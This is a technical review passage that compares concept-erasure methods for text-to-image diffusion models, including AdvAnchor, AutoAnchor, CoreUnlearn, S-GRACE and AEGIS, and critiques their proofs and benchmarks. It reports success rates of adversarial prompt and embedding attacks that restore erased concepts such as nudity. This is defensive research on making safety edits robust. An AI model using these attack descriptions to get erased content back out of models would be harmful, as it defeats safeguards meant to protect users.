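A close target can be hard to attack. SuMa also uses one and resisted CCE well, probably because it searches for surviving embeddings and erases those too. A developer could in principle combine AGE's targets with such a search. AEGIS instead optimises the target itself for robustness.

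### Does overlap between concepts limit every target?

Perhaps no target can both resist attack and spare concepts close to the erased one. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that every erasure method faces this trade-off, whatever its target, because concepts overlap inside the model.

They describe a concept by the activations, or internal values, that prompts for it produce at one cross-attention layer. Together, these activations form a region. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction of the erased concept's region, slightly enlarged, that other concepts' regions also cover. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model shows the erased concept. Let $\gamma$ be a limit on how far the edit shifts activations, on average, for prompts about other concepts. The theorem says that

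$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ is the most that the probability of seeing a concept can change per unit of shift in the activations. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no edit can achieve both perfect erasure and zero change to other concepts.

The proof starts with a prompt that used to produce a horse. Robust erasure must lower the probability of a horse by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so it must move the activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The activations of donkey prompts in the same region then have to move as well. If these prompts make up at least a fraction $\kappa$ of all prompts about other concepts, the result follows.

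This relies on three assumptions. The first is that the constant $L$ exists, so that small shifts in activations can't cause large changes in the picture. The second is that robust erasure moves every activation in the concept's region by some minimum distance. The third, which appears only in the appendix proof, is that at least a fraction $\kappa$ of prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap.

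Wang and colleagues tested the first assumption on hundreds of pairs of prompts and found no violations, with $L$ at about 0.174. But they compared different prompts in the original model, while the proof concerns the same prompt before and after an edit. To check the second assumption, they measured how activations shifted under six methods that erased "horse". In all six, the activations for horse prompts moved noticeably, and the activations for related animals moved more than those for castles and cars.

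The third assumption is much less plausible. Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ at 0.89 for "dog", with five neighbours, and use a vocabulary of 65 concepts. Even if every prompt for the five neighbours fell in the overlap, they would account for only 5 of the 64 other concepts, or 8% of prompts, while the assumption requires 89%. The coefficient measures how much of the dog region is shared, which is weak evidence of how many other prompts land there. The theorem is more convincing if it is limited to close neighbours.

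The proof also assumes that an edit can't affect a horse prompt and a donkey prompt differently if their activations are similar at the chosen layer. This assumption may not hold, because the measurement averages over the whole image and activations at other layers may still differ between the two prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on five targets, but did not test AGE. No method removed the target from more than 90% of images generated from prompts that named it while keeping more than 80% of the original accuracy on neighbouring concepts. STEREO damaged neighbouring concepts more where the estimated overlap was larger. It kept 32% of the original accuracy on the neighbours of "castle", where $\kappa$ was 0.27, but only 2% on those of "dog".

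However, the neighbours of "dog" were puppies, Labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, all of which are dogs. A model that never shows a dog can't show a Labrador, so losing these neighbours is part of erasing "dog". The neighbours of "castle", such as palaces and cathedrals, are mostly different kinds of building. The comparison therefore partly measures whether the neighbours belong to the erased concept. Across five further targets and four methods, average accuracy on neighbours fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the estimated overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

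The closest numerical match to the theorem is also fragile, because Wang and colleagues measured the shifts in neighbours' activations at one layer and $\kappa$ at another. With those measurements, the average shift under STEREO was nearly proportional to $\kappa$, at 281 to 304 times its value across the five targets. At the layer where they measured the shifts, their estimates of $\kappa$ are 0.39 for "castle" and 0.36 for "cat", and the ratio of shift to $\kappa$ varies more than threefold. They acknowledge that the absolute values depend on the layer and rely mainly on the ranking. They also note that they tested only objects, so the results may not apply to artistic styles or nudity.

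Some trade-off between close neighbours is still likely, since the NetFive results also show damage concentrated there, but there is plenty of room for better methods. RECE and STEREO removed the five targets almost equally well, from 99.4% and 99.8% of images whose prompts named them. Indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack", brought the target back 3.0% of the time with RECE and 3.5% with STEREO. RECE kept 56.1% of the accuracy on neighbours, while STEREO kept only 18.0%. Overlap can't explain this difference, because both methods were tested on the same concepts. STEREO may lose some of this accuracy in exchange for much better resistance to learned embeddings, which this test didn't include.

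*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* limits how far the erased concept moves, without requiring it to match a target exactly. It pushes the concept's representation away from the original only until their similarity falls below a chosen limit. It also penalises the model if the concept loses more than 60% of its original similarity to a general concept, such as "person". The paper reports a better trade-off than earlier methods for celebrities, styles and characters, but the developer still has to choose the general concept by hand.

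## AdvAnchor, S-GRACE and AutoAnchor: constructing a close replacement

Most developers pick a replacement from existing words. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, for example, replaces Mickey Mouse with "cartoon" and a MacBook with "laptop". AGE, by Bui and colleagues, automates the choice but still searches a list of words. But the best replacement may not match any existing word. An embedding can be any list of numbers, so an optimiser can construct one that resembles the erased concept but lacks the features that make the concept recognisable.

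AdvAnchor and AutoAnchor construct replacements to spare other concepts, and their main experiments don't include attacks. S-GRACE combines a constructed replacement with a search for adversarial embeddings and resists text attacks well.

### What a good replacement leaves out

In *AdvAnchor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tested replacements written in ordinary language, changing only the replacement and keeping the fine-tuning the same. For each erased concept, ChatGPT suggested its closest relative, something it imitates, its parent category and something as different from it as possible. They repeated each erasure three times because identical settings gave noticeably different results.

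Replacement words closer to the erased concept usually did less damage to other concepts, as Bui and colleagues also found. Putting the same long sentence in front of both the erased concept and its replacement also helped, and longer sentences generally helped more, probably because the shared text makes the model's two predictions more alike, so training has less to change.

Zhao and colleagues also tried describing the replacement by the features it shares with the erased concept. A second version left out the erased concept's defining features, and it usually erased the concept more thoroughly and preserved other concepts better than the alternatives. The researchers concluded that a replacement should be as close as possible to the erased concept without having its defining features.

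### AdvAnchor: a small change to the concept's embedding

AdvAnchor constructs such a replacement by adding a vector $\delta$ to the embedding of the concept's name. The same $\delta$ has to work for every training image and noise level, so the researchers call it a universal perturbation. They tried two losses for finding it. The prediction loss compares the frozen model's noise predictions with and without $\delta$:

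$$\min_\delta \; \cos\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c_e + \delta),\; \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c_e)\big)$$

The direction loss first subtracts the unconditional prediction from each. With $d(p)$ again standing for the direction of a prompt $p$, it is:

$$\min_\delta \; \cos\big(d(c_e + \delta),\; d(c_e)\big)$$

In both cases, the search stops when the cosine reaches zero, meaning that the two vectors are at right angles.

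In the springer example, the unconditional prediction is $(2,1)$ and the springer direction is $(1,2)$. A perturbed embedding with the direction $(1,-0.5)$ would satisfy the direction loss, because $1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-0.5) = 0$. The resulting target is $(3, 0.5)$, the same as STEREO's. ESD's target, $(1,-1)$, would satisfy the prediction loss, because it is at right angles to the original prediction, $(3,3)$. In a real model, the prediction loss is harder to satisfy than the direction loss. Both predictions estimate the noise in the same image, so they start out nearly parallel, and $\delta$ has to make a large change to bring them to a right angle.

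For each training image, AdvAnchor takes up to 30 search steps and then updates the weights once. It makes only 50 weight updates, all in the cross-attention layers. A penalty keeps the unconditional prediction close to the original.

The "adversarial" in AdvAnchor's name refers to the finding that a tiny change to a network's input can change its output dramatically, not to training against an attacker. The search uses only the frozen original model, so it can't find prompts that still produce the concept after erasure.

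Zhao and colleagues erased nine artistic styles and nine kinds of object, one at a time. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the requested style or object:

| Method | Erased style | Other styles | Erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| ESD | 2.8% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 81.0% |
| Concept Ablation | 20.9% | 94.2% | 16.8% | 82.5% |
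| AdvAnchor, prediction loss | 4.2% | 94.1% | 3.1% | 85.7% |
| AdvAnchor, direction loss | 10.2% | 95.8% | 18.3% | 82.9% |

The prediction loss erased about as thoroughly as ESD and did less damage. It changes the embedding only slightly, but its images for the erased styles ended up further from the originals than ESD's, with an average FID of 417 compared with 310. The direction loss kept them closer, at 280, and preserved other styles best, but on objects it performed almost the same as Concept Ablation. Both losses were much worse than ESD at erasing Van Gogh's style, which the averages don't show. The classifier still recognised it in 34.0% of images with the prediction loss and 31.2% with the direction loss, compared with 4.8% for ESD.

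Allowing more search steps helped erase nudity with the prediction loss but made little difference with the direction loss. The original model produced 815 images with exposed body parts. With the prediction loss, raising the limit from 20 search steps to 50 cut the average from 205 images to 95. With the direction loss, the average stayed between 199 and 238 because the search soon reached its stopping point.

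Comparisons with other methods don't isolate the effect of the constructed replacement, because the penalty on the unconditional prediction also affects the results. Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) later tested the same kind of penalty on other methods in *CoreUnlearn*. Adding it to Concept Ablation lowered recognition of erased objects from 12.4% to 7.2% and raised recognition of other objects from 75.7% to 82.9%. That gain in retention is larger than AdvAnchor's lead over Concept Ablation in the table.

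### AutoAnchor: matching where the concept appears

Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026) argue in *AutoAnchor* that hand-picked replacements bias the weight update even when they seem sensible. Most combinations of the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion latent don't correspond to a realistic picture. The argument starts from the common hypothesis that the realistic ones lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, perhaps a few hundred.

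Training moves the prediction for the erased concept along the difference between the frozen model's predictions for the concept and for the replacement. Wen and colleagues split this difference into a part along the surface, which turns one realistic picture into another, and a part that leaves the surface, which damages the picture. They prove that with an empty prompt or a biased replacement, nearly all of the difference points off the surface.

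The proof makes the doubtful assumption that this difference behaves like a random direction. If the surface has 1,000 dimensions, about 94% of a random direction's squared length lies off it, so the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. But with an empty prompt, the difference is the concept's own direction, which guidance uses to make realistic pictures of the concept. In a later proof, Wen and colleagues themselves treat the true part of this difference as lying entirely along the surface and attribute the rest to the model's errors. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that hand-picked words cause bias.

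Their experiment on the word "grumpy" is more informative. They erased it with six methods, trying five words and an empty prompt as replacements. "Angry" seems the most natural choice, but it gave an FID of 225 to 231 in every method, compared with about 160 for AutoAnchor's replacement. "Cold" did almost as well as AutoAnchor's replacement. Intuition about which words are close can evidently be a poor guide, at least for adjectives.

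AutoAnchor builds its replacement in two stages. In the first, a language model writes sentences containing the concept's name, then hides the name and predicts words that could fill the gap. For "Porsche", the ten most frequent predictions were car, Porsche, vehicle, Ferrari, BMW, motorcycle, Audi, Mercedes, truck and convertible. AutoAnchor groups these words by their embeddings, discards the group containing the erased concept and averages the rest. In this example, it discarded all the makes of car and averaged car, vehicle, motorcycle, truck and convertible. Discarding that group is meant to remove synonyms, but it also removed Ferrari, the kind of closely related concept that worked best in Bui and colleagues' experiments.

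The second stage brings the average closer to the concept. Each cross-attention layer produces a map showing how strongly each region of the image responds to a word. AutoAnchor adjusts the replacement's embedding $a$ so that the frozen model's maps for it match those for the erased concept:

$$\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\,\sum_l \big\|A_l(z_t, c_e) - A_l(z_t, a)\big\|^2$$

Here $A_l$ is the map at layer $l$. If "Porsche" affects the middle of a street scene, the replacement should affect the same area. The concept's own embedding would match perfectly, so one penalty keeps $a$ at least a minimum distance from it, and another stops $a$ from moving too far away.

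AutoAnchor finishes the replacement before fine-tuning begins and then keeps it fixed. The search rewards closeness and involves no attacker.

Wen and colleagues' tests isolate the target's effect better than AdvAnchor's because they put the finished replacement into seven existing methods. They measured removal by the CLIP score between the images and the erased concept, where a lower score is better. For Van Gogh, the finished replacement lowered Concept Ablation's score from 30.85 to 25.02, while the average from the first stage alone raised it slightly, to 31.29. On average across the seven methods, the first stage alone barely changed removal of Van Gogh, and both stages together improved it by 6.3%.

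These gains are small relative to the noise. Average improvements in removal ranged from 3.1% to 6.3% across seven erased concepts, and Wen and colleagues report a margin of error of up to 5%. For Mickey Mouse, one method improved by 28%, while the other six improved by an average of 2.7%. FID was even noisier. When the researchers repeated the Porsche test with five language models, the FID of one unmodified baseline ranged from 164 to 207, even though that baseline doesn't use a language model.

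The choice of replacement also matters less in some methods than in others. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares an empty prompt, a random replacement and the method's own choice with everything else fixed. On five everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, recognition of the erased class averaged 7.4% with the empty prompt, 6.2% with the random replacement and 4.6% with the method's own choice. Recognition of retained classes differed by less than one percentage point. When the method erased 100 celebrities at once, replacing them with "car" instead of an empty prompt raised retained accuracy from 91.6% to 94.7%. "Car" is not close to a celebrity, so an empty prompt may be a poor choice for reasons other than distance.

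Wen and colleagues report no experiments that attack the model. They criticise methods without a replacement for being easy to bypass with adversarial prompts, but they support their claim that AutoAnchor is robust with CLIP scores and FID under ordinary prompts. They didn't use a nudity detector either. AutoAnchor adds only 4–8% to the training time, or roughly 40 to 70 seconds.

### CoreUnlearn: changing one component of the prediction

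AdvAnchor and AutoAnchor search for a replacement among text embeddings. CoreUnlearn instead works directly on the concept's direction in the noise prediction and is designed to change only the part that identifies the concept.

To find this part, Zhao and colleagues train a small network to split the direction into four components. They compare the direction with two altered versions, one computed with different image noise and the other with a slightly changed text embedding. The network learns which components should stay the same under each change. They assume that a concept's identity is the component that changes with the text but not with the image noise. Fine-tuning then pushes this component away from its original value while holding the other three in place. It stops once the component has moved by a set fraction of the whole direction's length, 3% by default.

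With the same penalty on the unconditional prediction, CoreUnlearn left 9.4% of erased objects recognisable, compared with 7.2% for Concept Ablation, but preserved 87.8% of the others, compared with 82.9%. Raising the limit from 3% to 6% cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 227 to 80. A test that moved each component in turn supports the researchers' choice of component. Only one other component preserved the model comparably well, and moving it left more of the erased concept recognisable.

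Zhao and colleagues call this "shallower" erasure, in contrast to the "deeper" erasure needed to resist attacks, and say CoreUnlearn remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

### S-GRACE and the few-sample problem

S-GRACE trains against an attacker. Yin and colleagues began with a weakness in earlier adversarial training. To judge how well an embedding brings back the erased concept, a search should average the model's error over many noise levels and many random draws of noise. Each combination of noise level and draw is one sample and requires a pass through the U-Net, so AdvUnlearn and RACE save time by using far fewer samples.

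To measure the cost of these shortcuts, Yin and colleagues ran ten-step searches on three ESD models whose training they had stopped early, so that some of the concept remained. They generated 100 images from the embeddings that each kind of search found and measured how well the images matched a description of the concept. Higher CLIP scores mean that the search recovered the concept more clearly:

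| Search | Samples in total | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new samples per step | 100 | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 | 26.22 |
| One new sample per step, as in AdvUnlearn | 10 | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 | 24.97 |
| One sample throughout, as in RACE | 1 | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 | 23.79 |
| One sample, with S-GRACE's prior | 1 | 26.69 | 23.42 | 24.08 | 24.73 |

The problem is clearest for nudity, whereas for Van Gogh, 10 samples worked as well as 100. AdvUnlearn normally takes 30 steps, so it would also use more samples than it did in this test.

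S-GRACE keeps the single sample and adds a semantic prior, a term that favours embeddings whose meaning is close to the erased concept's:

$$\min_{c'} \; \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c')\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(T(c_e), T(c'))\big)$$

Here $T$ is the original text encoder, $c'$ is the adversarial embedding, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. Running the encoder takes little computation, so the prior adds little overhead.

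The prior recovered about 40% of the CLIP score lost by using one sample instead of 100. This partly reflects the choice of measure, since the prior uses a CLIP text encoder and the CLIP score is higher for images with similar qualities. Yin and colleagues also measured how closely the images resembled those from the 100-sample search. One sample gave a similarity of 0.606, adding the prior raised it only to 0.614, and ten samples without the prior reached 0.644. Adding the prior to the ten-sample search lowered the similarity. The prior therefore produces clearer examples of the concept but does little to bring them closer to those found by the 100-sample search.

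### A replacement defined by two opposing terms

After each search, S-GRACE trains the text encoder on the embeddings it found. With $T_\theta$ for the edited encoder, the loss for each embedding is:

$$\big[1 + \cos(T(c_e), T_\theta(c'))\big] + \alpha\,\big[1 - \cos(T(c'), T_\theta(c'))\big]$$

The first term pushes the new meaning of $c'$ away from the erased concept, and the second keeps it near the old meaning. Another term limits changes to the encoder's output for 16 retention prompts. GPT-4 supplies these prompts when asked for keywords that often appear with the concept but are unrelated to it.

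The S-GRACE loss implies a replacement, though nobody chooses it. Let $u$ and $v$ be the original meanings of the concept and the adversarial embedding, both scaled to length 1. If the encoder could give $c'$ any meaning without affecting other prompts, the loss would be lowest when that meaning pointed in the direction $\alpha v - u$. S-GRACE therefore subtracts the concept, as ESD does, but it works on text embeddings and starts from the adversarial embedding's original meaning.

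At the paper's setting of $\alpha = 1.2$, an embedding with a similarity of 0.8 to the concept would end up with a similarity of about −0.06 to it and 0.55 to its own original meaning. One that started at 0.95 would still have a similarity of 0.35 to the concept, and one identical to the concept wouldn't move at all. The search therefore has to find embeddings that bring back the concept without meaning exactly the same thing.

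This may explain why, surprisingly, nudity erasure was less robust with a stronger prior than with the default. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 73.94% of prompts without the prior, 12.68% at the default strength of $\lambda = 0.1$ and 37.32% at $\lambda = 0.5$. Yin and colleagues suggest that too strong a prior lowers the quality of the embeddings. A strong prior could also bring the embeddings so close to the concept that the erasing loss hardly changes them. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts was higher at $\lambda = 0.5$ than at the default, which fits a smaller change to the encoder.

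Without the term that keeps $c'$ near its old meaning, no attack by UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded, but the FID rose from 15.01 to 91.12 because the model no longer generated coherent images. Removing the retention prompts had a similar effect. The model therefore needs some constraint on what replaces the concept. S-GRACE didn't combine its search with a fixed replacement, such as "a clothed person", so these tests don't show that its implied replacement is better than a fixed one.

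### Robust to text, but not to learned embeddings

Yin and colleagues compared S-GRACE with earlier methods for erasing nudity, running some of the tests themselves and taking other results from published papers:

| Method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.00% | 75.00% | 80.00% | 26.06% | not tested | 14.36 | 40 |
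| RACE | 5.00% | 49.00% | 47.00% | 19.72% | 71.13% | 16.05 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75% | 19.72% | 21.13% | 16.90% | 57.75% | 15.04 | 1,170 |
| STEREO | 3.52% | 29.58% | 30.99% | 7.75% | 5.63% | 15.70 | 40 |
| S-GRACE | 2.11% | 14.79% | 12.68% | 5.63% | 59.86% | 15.01 | 4 |

On the 142 nudity prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 18 times against S-GRACE and 30 times against AdvUnlearn. The comparison with STEREO depends heavily on the test, since Srivatsan and colleagues measured a much lower rate with different prompts. None of the three text attacks succeeded against S-GRACE for Van Gogh, and none had a success rate above 4% for four kinds of object.

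S-GRACE takes four minutes because it does far less searching than AdvUnlearn. It runs four rounds, each with eight embeddings and ten search steps per embedding, or 320 steps in total. Yin and colleagues count 800 adversarial embeddings for AdvUnlearn, which at 30 steps each comes to 24,000 steps. S-GRACE's 200 weight updates also take little compute because they involve only the text encoder.

With so few embeddings, the choice of retention prompts matters. When Yin and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 instead of GPT-4 to suggest them, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate nearly doubled, to 23.94%. They say this version still outperforms the other methods, but the same attack succeeds slightly less often against AdvUnlearn.

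The search also fails on broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 37.62% of prompts after S-GRACE had erased "violence" and 73.47% after it had erased "illegal activity". When the researchers generated images from the adversarial embeddings for these two concepts, the images consistently failed to show the concept, so the encoder had been training on embeddings that didn't represent it. Embeddings for "church" and "Van Gogh" also scored poorly, but this was because the first two rounds had already removed nearly all traces of those concepts.

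The edited encoder, like AdvUnlearn's, also works in other models. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against it was 22.70% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 23.24% in Protogen and 43.97% in DreamShaper. The attack succeeded less often against AdvUnlearn's encoder in version 1.5, but more often in the two community models.

CCE succeeded on 59.86% of prompts against S-GRACE, slightly more than against AdvUnlearn and about ten times as many as against STEREO. Yin and colleagues attribute CCE's success against S-GRACE to its much more extensive sampling, which finds embeddings that a ten-step search misses. STEREO trains against CCE's kind of search and is more robust to it, but takes ten times as long. Like AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE leaves what the U-Net learned about nudity in place.

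## AEGIS: re-optimising the erasure target during training

AGE, AdvAnchor and AutoAnchor optimise the erasure target to spare other concepts. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, optimises it to make the erased concept harder to recover. It keeps ESD's negated target but subtracts the direction of the adversarial erasure target (AET) instead of the direction of the concept's name, and it adjusts the AET before each weight update.

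When Li and colleagues added the AET to plain ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity fell from 76.05% to 26.06%, or from 108 of 142 prompts to 37. The 59.16-point drop relative to AdvUnlearn mentioned in their text is for AdvUnlearn with the AET; for ESD with the AET, the drop is 38.73 points. They argue that the AET improves results because it lies closer to the centre of the concept than a single word does. The formula for updating the AET gives little support to this explanation, and it doesn't produce a stronger push away from the concept either.

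### The centre of a concept

Most erasure methods train on a single prompt, and Li and colleagues ask whether one prompt can be enough. A diffusion model can also work as a classifier, so they treat the noise it predicts for a word as that word's position, and words with similar meanings as a cluster with a centre.

In this picture, "nudity" may lie near the edge of its own cluster, so erasing it would affect the words beside it but not those on the far side. Li and colleagues suppose that an attacker's optimised prompt ends up near the centre, where erasing "nudity" has little effect. A large enough change to the weights would cover the whole cluster, but it would also damage other concepts. They think this is why robust methods tend to lose image quality. They instead subtract an embedding taken from the middle of the cluster, rather than that of the concept's name.

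### Distances between five words

To test this idea, Li and colleagues measured noise predictions for "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". They used three squared distances, all at the last timestep $T$, where the latent is almost pure noise and generation begins:

| Distance | Definition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| $d_0$ | $\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T, c_i) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T, c_j)\|^2$ | two words in the original model |
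| $d_1$ | $\|\epsilon_\theta(z_T, c_i) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T, c_j)\|^2$ | a word in the edited model and a word in the original |
| $d_2$ | $\|\epsilon_\theta(z_T, c_i) - \epsilon_\theta(z_T, c_j^*)\|^2$ | a word and an adversarial version of a word, both in the edited model |

In the original model, "naked" was close to "nudity" and the other three words were further away. After ESD had erased "nudity", $d_1$ was much larger for "nudity" and "naked" but had changed little for the other three. This is reasonable evidence that training on one word has less effect on words further from it.

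It is less clear that the effect should have reached all five words. "Impure" can describe water or metal, and a model that rarely draws nudity for that word should keep its old response. Noise distances don't show whether the model failed to erase nudity or succeeded in preserving something else. Counting how often the original model produces nudity for each word would help tell these cases apart.

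The results for $d_2$ are harder to interpret. After ESD, $d_2$ was small for all five words, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of vulnerability. After training with the AET, it was much larger for every word, on a chart whose scale is ten times that of the ESD chart. But a successful attack has to make the edited model respond differently than it does to the erased word, so if the adversarial prompt gives nearly the same prediction as that word, the attack hasn't achieved much at that timestep.

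Suppose ESD moves the prediction for "nudity" a squared distance of 20 from the original, and the adversarial prediction is within a squared distance of 2 of the edited one. These numbers are invented but fit the scales of the two charts. The squared distance between the adversarial prediction and the original must then be at least $(\sqrt{20} - \sqrt{2})^2 \approx 9.4$, so the attack hasn't restored the original response at this timestep. Yet UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from ESD on about three quarters of the prompts, so the attack must have most of its effect at other timesteps.

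That is plausible, because a latent that is almost pure noise contains little information about the picture. The best noise prediction is then close to a copy of the input, whatever the prompt. *SDErasure* uses a diffusion classifier to find the timesteps that matter most for generating a concept, and measuring distances at those timesteps would be more informative. It would also help to measure the distance between the edited model's prediction for the adversarial prompt and the original model's prediction for the erased word. The P4D attack minimises this distance, so a large value would be a much better sign of robustness than a large $d_2$.

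Li and colleagues also rely on $d_2$ for their claim about the centre. They hypothesise that the adversarial prompts lie near the middle of the cluster because these prompts were close to all five words. But in the ESD model these distances were on the same scale as the distances between the five words in the original model, so an adversarial prompt could be just another member of the cluster. Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial searches with few samples often produce embeddings that represent the concept poorly, which is another reason not to assume that an optimised prompt lies at its centre.

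### What Proposition 3.1 proves

Li and colleagues support their use of noise distances with a lower bound on how far erasure must move the model's prediction. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the erasing loss, averaged over timesteps, and let $\Delta_T$ be the squared distance at the last timestep between the original prediction for the erased prompt and the erasure target. Proposition 3.1 says that if $\delta < \Delta_T$, then

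$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_T, c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T, c_e)\big\|^2 \;\ge\; \big(\sqrt{\Delta_T} - \sqrt{\delta}\big)^2$$

The bound relies on the triangle inequality. In the springer example, ESD's target is a squared distance of 20 from the original prediction, so a model that matches the target exactly has moved its prediction by that same squared distance.

The proof has a gap, because a small average loss doesn't guarantee a small loss at the last timestep. Suppose the edited model matches its target perfectly at 999 of 1,000 timesteps but keeps its original prediction at the last, where $\Delta_T = 20$. The loss at that timestep is 20, so the average is 0.02. According to the proposition, the prediction at the last timestep must have moved by at least $(\sqrt{20} - \sqrt{0.02})^2 \approx 18.8$, but it hasn't moved at all.

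The proof establishes a version of the bound for the average shift over all timesteps, but then applies the same inequality to a single timestep, which isn't valid. With 1,000 equally likely timesteps, the loss at any one of them can be up to 1,000 times the average, so replacing $\delta$ with $1{,}000\,\delta$ would repair the bound but make it much weaker. A real U-Net responds similarly at neighbouring timesteps, so it is unlikely to behave as badly as this example. Still, Li and colleagues took all their measurements at the last timestep.

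A repaired bound would still cover only the prompt in the loss, "nudity", but the argument for AEGIS is about other prompts, such as "sexual" or an adversarial prompt.

The bound also doesn't favour the AET over the concept's name. If $d$ is the direction of the name and $d'$ is the direction of the embedding to subtract, then with $\eta = 1$ the distance from the original prediction to the target is $\|d + d'\|$. When $d'$ is no longer than $d$, this distance is at most $2\|d\|$, and subtracting the name itself reaches that maximum. An AET would need a longer direction than the name's to guarantee a larger shift.

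### How the AET changes

The search for the AET adjusts an embedding $c'$ to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AET}} = \big\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e)\big\|^2 + \big\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c_e)\big\|^2$$

Both terms compare the frozen model's prediction for the AET with a prediction for the concept's name. The first uses the edited model's current prediction for the name, and the second uses the original one. Li and colleagues call these the updated and original centres of the concept. The aim is for the AET to adapt as fine-tuning changes the model's response.

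Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, as in the one-step version of AdvUnlearn:

$$c' \leftarrow c' - \beta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{c'}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AET}}\big)$$

The search adjusts one token at the start of the concept's prompt, initialised with random values. The AET for nudity therefore appears to be an invented word followed by "nudity", which leaves the search much less freedom than a completely new embedding would.

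In the first experiments, the search took ten steps. To save time, the full method takes only one step per weight update, with $\beta = 0.001$. Li and colleagues say that one step doesn't bring the AET close enough to the concept, so each search continues from the previous AET.

AEGIS also learns an adversarial prompt, $c^*$, as AdvUnlearn does. The two embeddings have different roles:

| | Adversarial prompt, $c^*$ | AET, $c'$ |
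|---|---|---|
| Model that receives it during the search | edited | frozen |
| Prediction the search aims for | the original one for the concept's name | a compromise between the original and current ones for the name |
| Use in the weight update | the prompt to erase | the embedding to subtract |

AEGIS computes a noise prediction from the adversarial erasure target (AET), and that prediction, not the AET itself, is the erasure target in the usual sense. Despite its name, the AET isn't an attack on the edited model either, because AEGIS never feeds the AET to that model while searching for it.

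### One training iteration

AEGIS trains the U-Net for 1,000 iterations, each with a batch of one. Leaving aside the rule that protects other concepts, an iteration has four steps:

1. Move the AET one step to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AET}}$.
2. Compute the erasure target from the frozen model, with $\eta = 1$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\big)$$

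3. Move the adversarial prompt one step to bring the edited model's prediction for it closer to the original prediction for the concept's name.
4. Update the weights to lower $\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2$.

In the springer example, the unconditional prediction is $(2,1)$. Suppose the frozen model predicts $(3.1, 2.8)$ for the current AET. Its direction is $(1.1, 1.8)$, so the target is $(0.9, -0.8)$. If the edited model predicts $(2.9, 2.8)$ for the adversarial prompt, the loss is $2^2 + 3.6^2 \approx 17$, and the weight update moves that prediction towards the target. At the next iteration, both the prompt and the target have changed.

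AdvUnlearn may get weak targets when its adversarial prompt has little effect on the frozen model. Separating the two embeddings could avoid this, because the AET search uses the frozen model and so favours an embedding that the frozen model responds to as it does to a springer. This may partly explain why AEGIS is more robust than AdvUnlearn. It can't explain the improvement over ESD, because ESD already subtracts the concept's plain name.

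### Near the concept or far from it?

AGE trains the model to imitate the prediction for its chosen concept, while AEGIS trains it to move away from the prediction for its chosen embedding. Bui and colleagues can therefore be right that a synonym makes a poor replacement target in AGE, even though Li and colleagues look for an embedding close to the erased concept in AEGIS.

Suppose the original model predicts $(3,3)$ for "English springer" and $(2.9, 2.8)$ for a synonym. If the synonym is used as a replacement target, the model can learn to predict $(2.9, 2.8)$ and still generate springers. If the synonym's direction is subtracted instead, the negated target is $(1.1, -0.8)$, on the other side of the unconditional prediction. Closer synonyms therefore make replacement targets weaker and negated targets stronger.

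Li and colleagues describe the AET inconsistently. In the abstract, they say that it approximates the centre of the concept, and in the method section, that it should be close to both the original and updated centres. In an appendix, they say that they deliberately chose it to be distant from the centre in both models. The update formula supports the first two descriptions, since each step reduces the distances to both centres. The appendix would make more sense if it referred to the noise prediction that AEGIS computes from the AET, because that prediction does lie on the opposite side.

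The main objective has a similar problem. Li and colleagues write it as a minimax problem, in which the weights minimise the erasing loss and the target maximises it:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde c}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, \tilde c)\big\|^2$$

(Here $\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, \tilde c)$ is their notation for the negated target, and the formula omits the retention loss.) Bui and colleagues also write AGE as a minimax problem, and their search maximises the training loss. The search in AEGIS minimises a different function, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AET}}$, and no step performs the maximisation.

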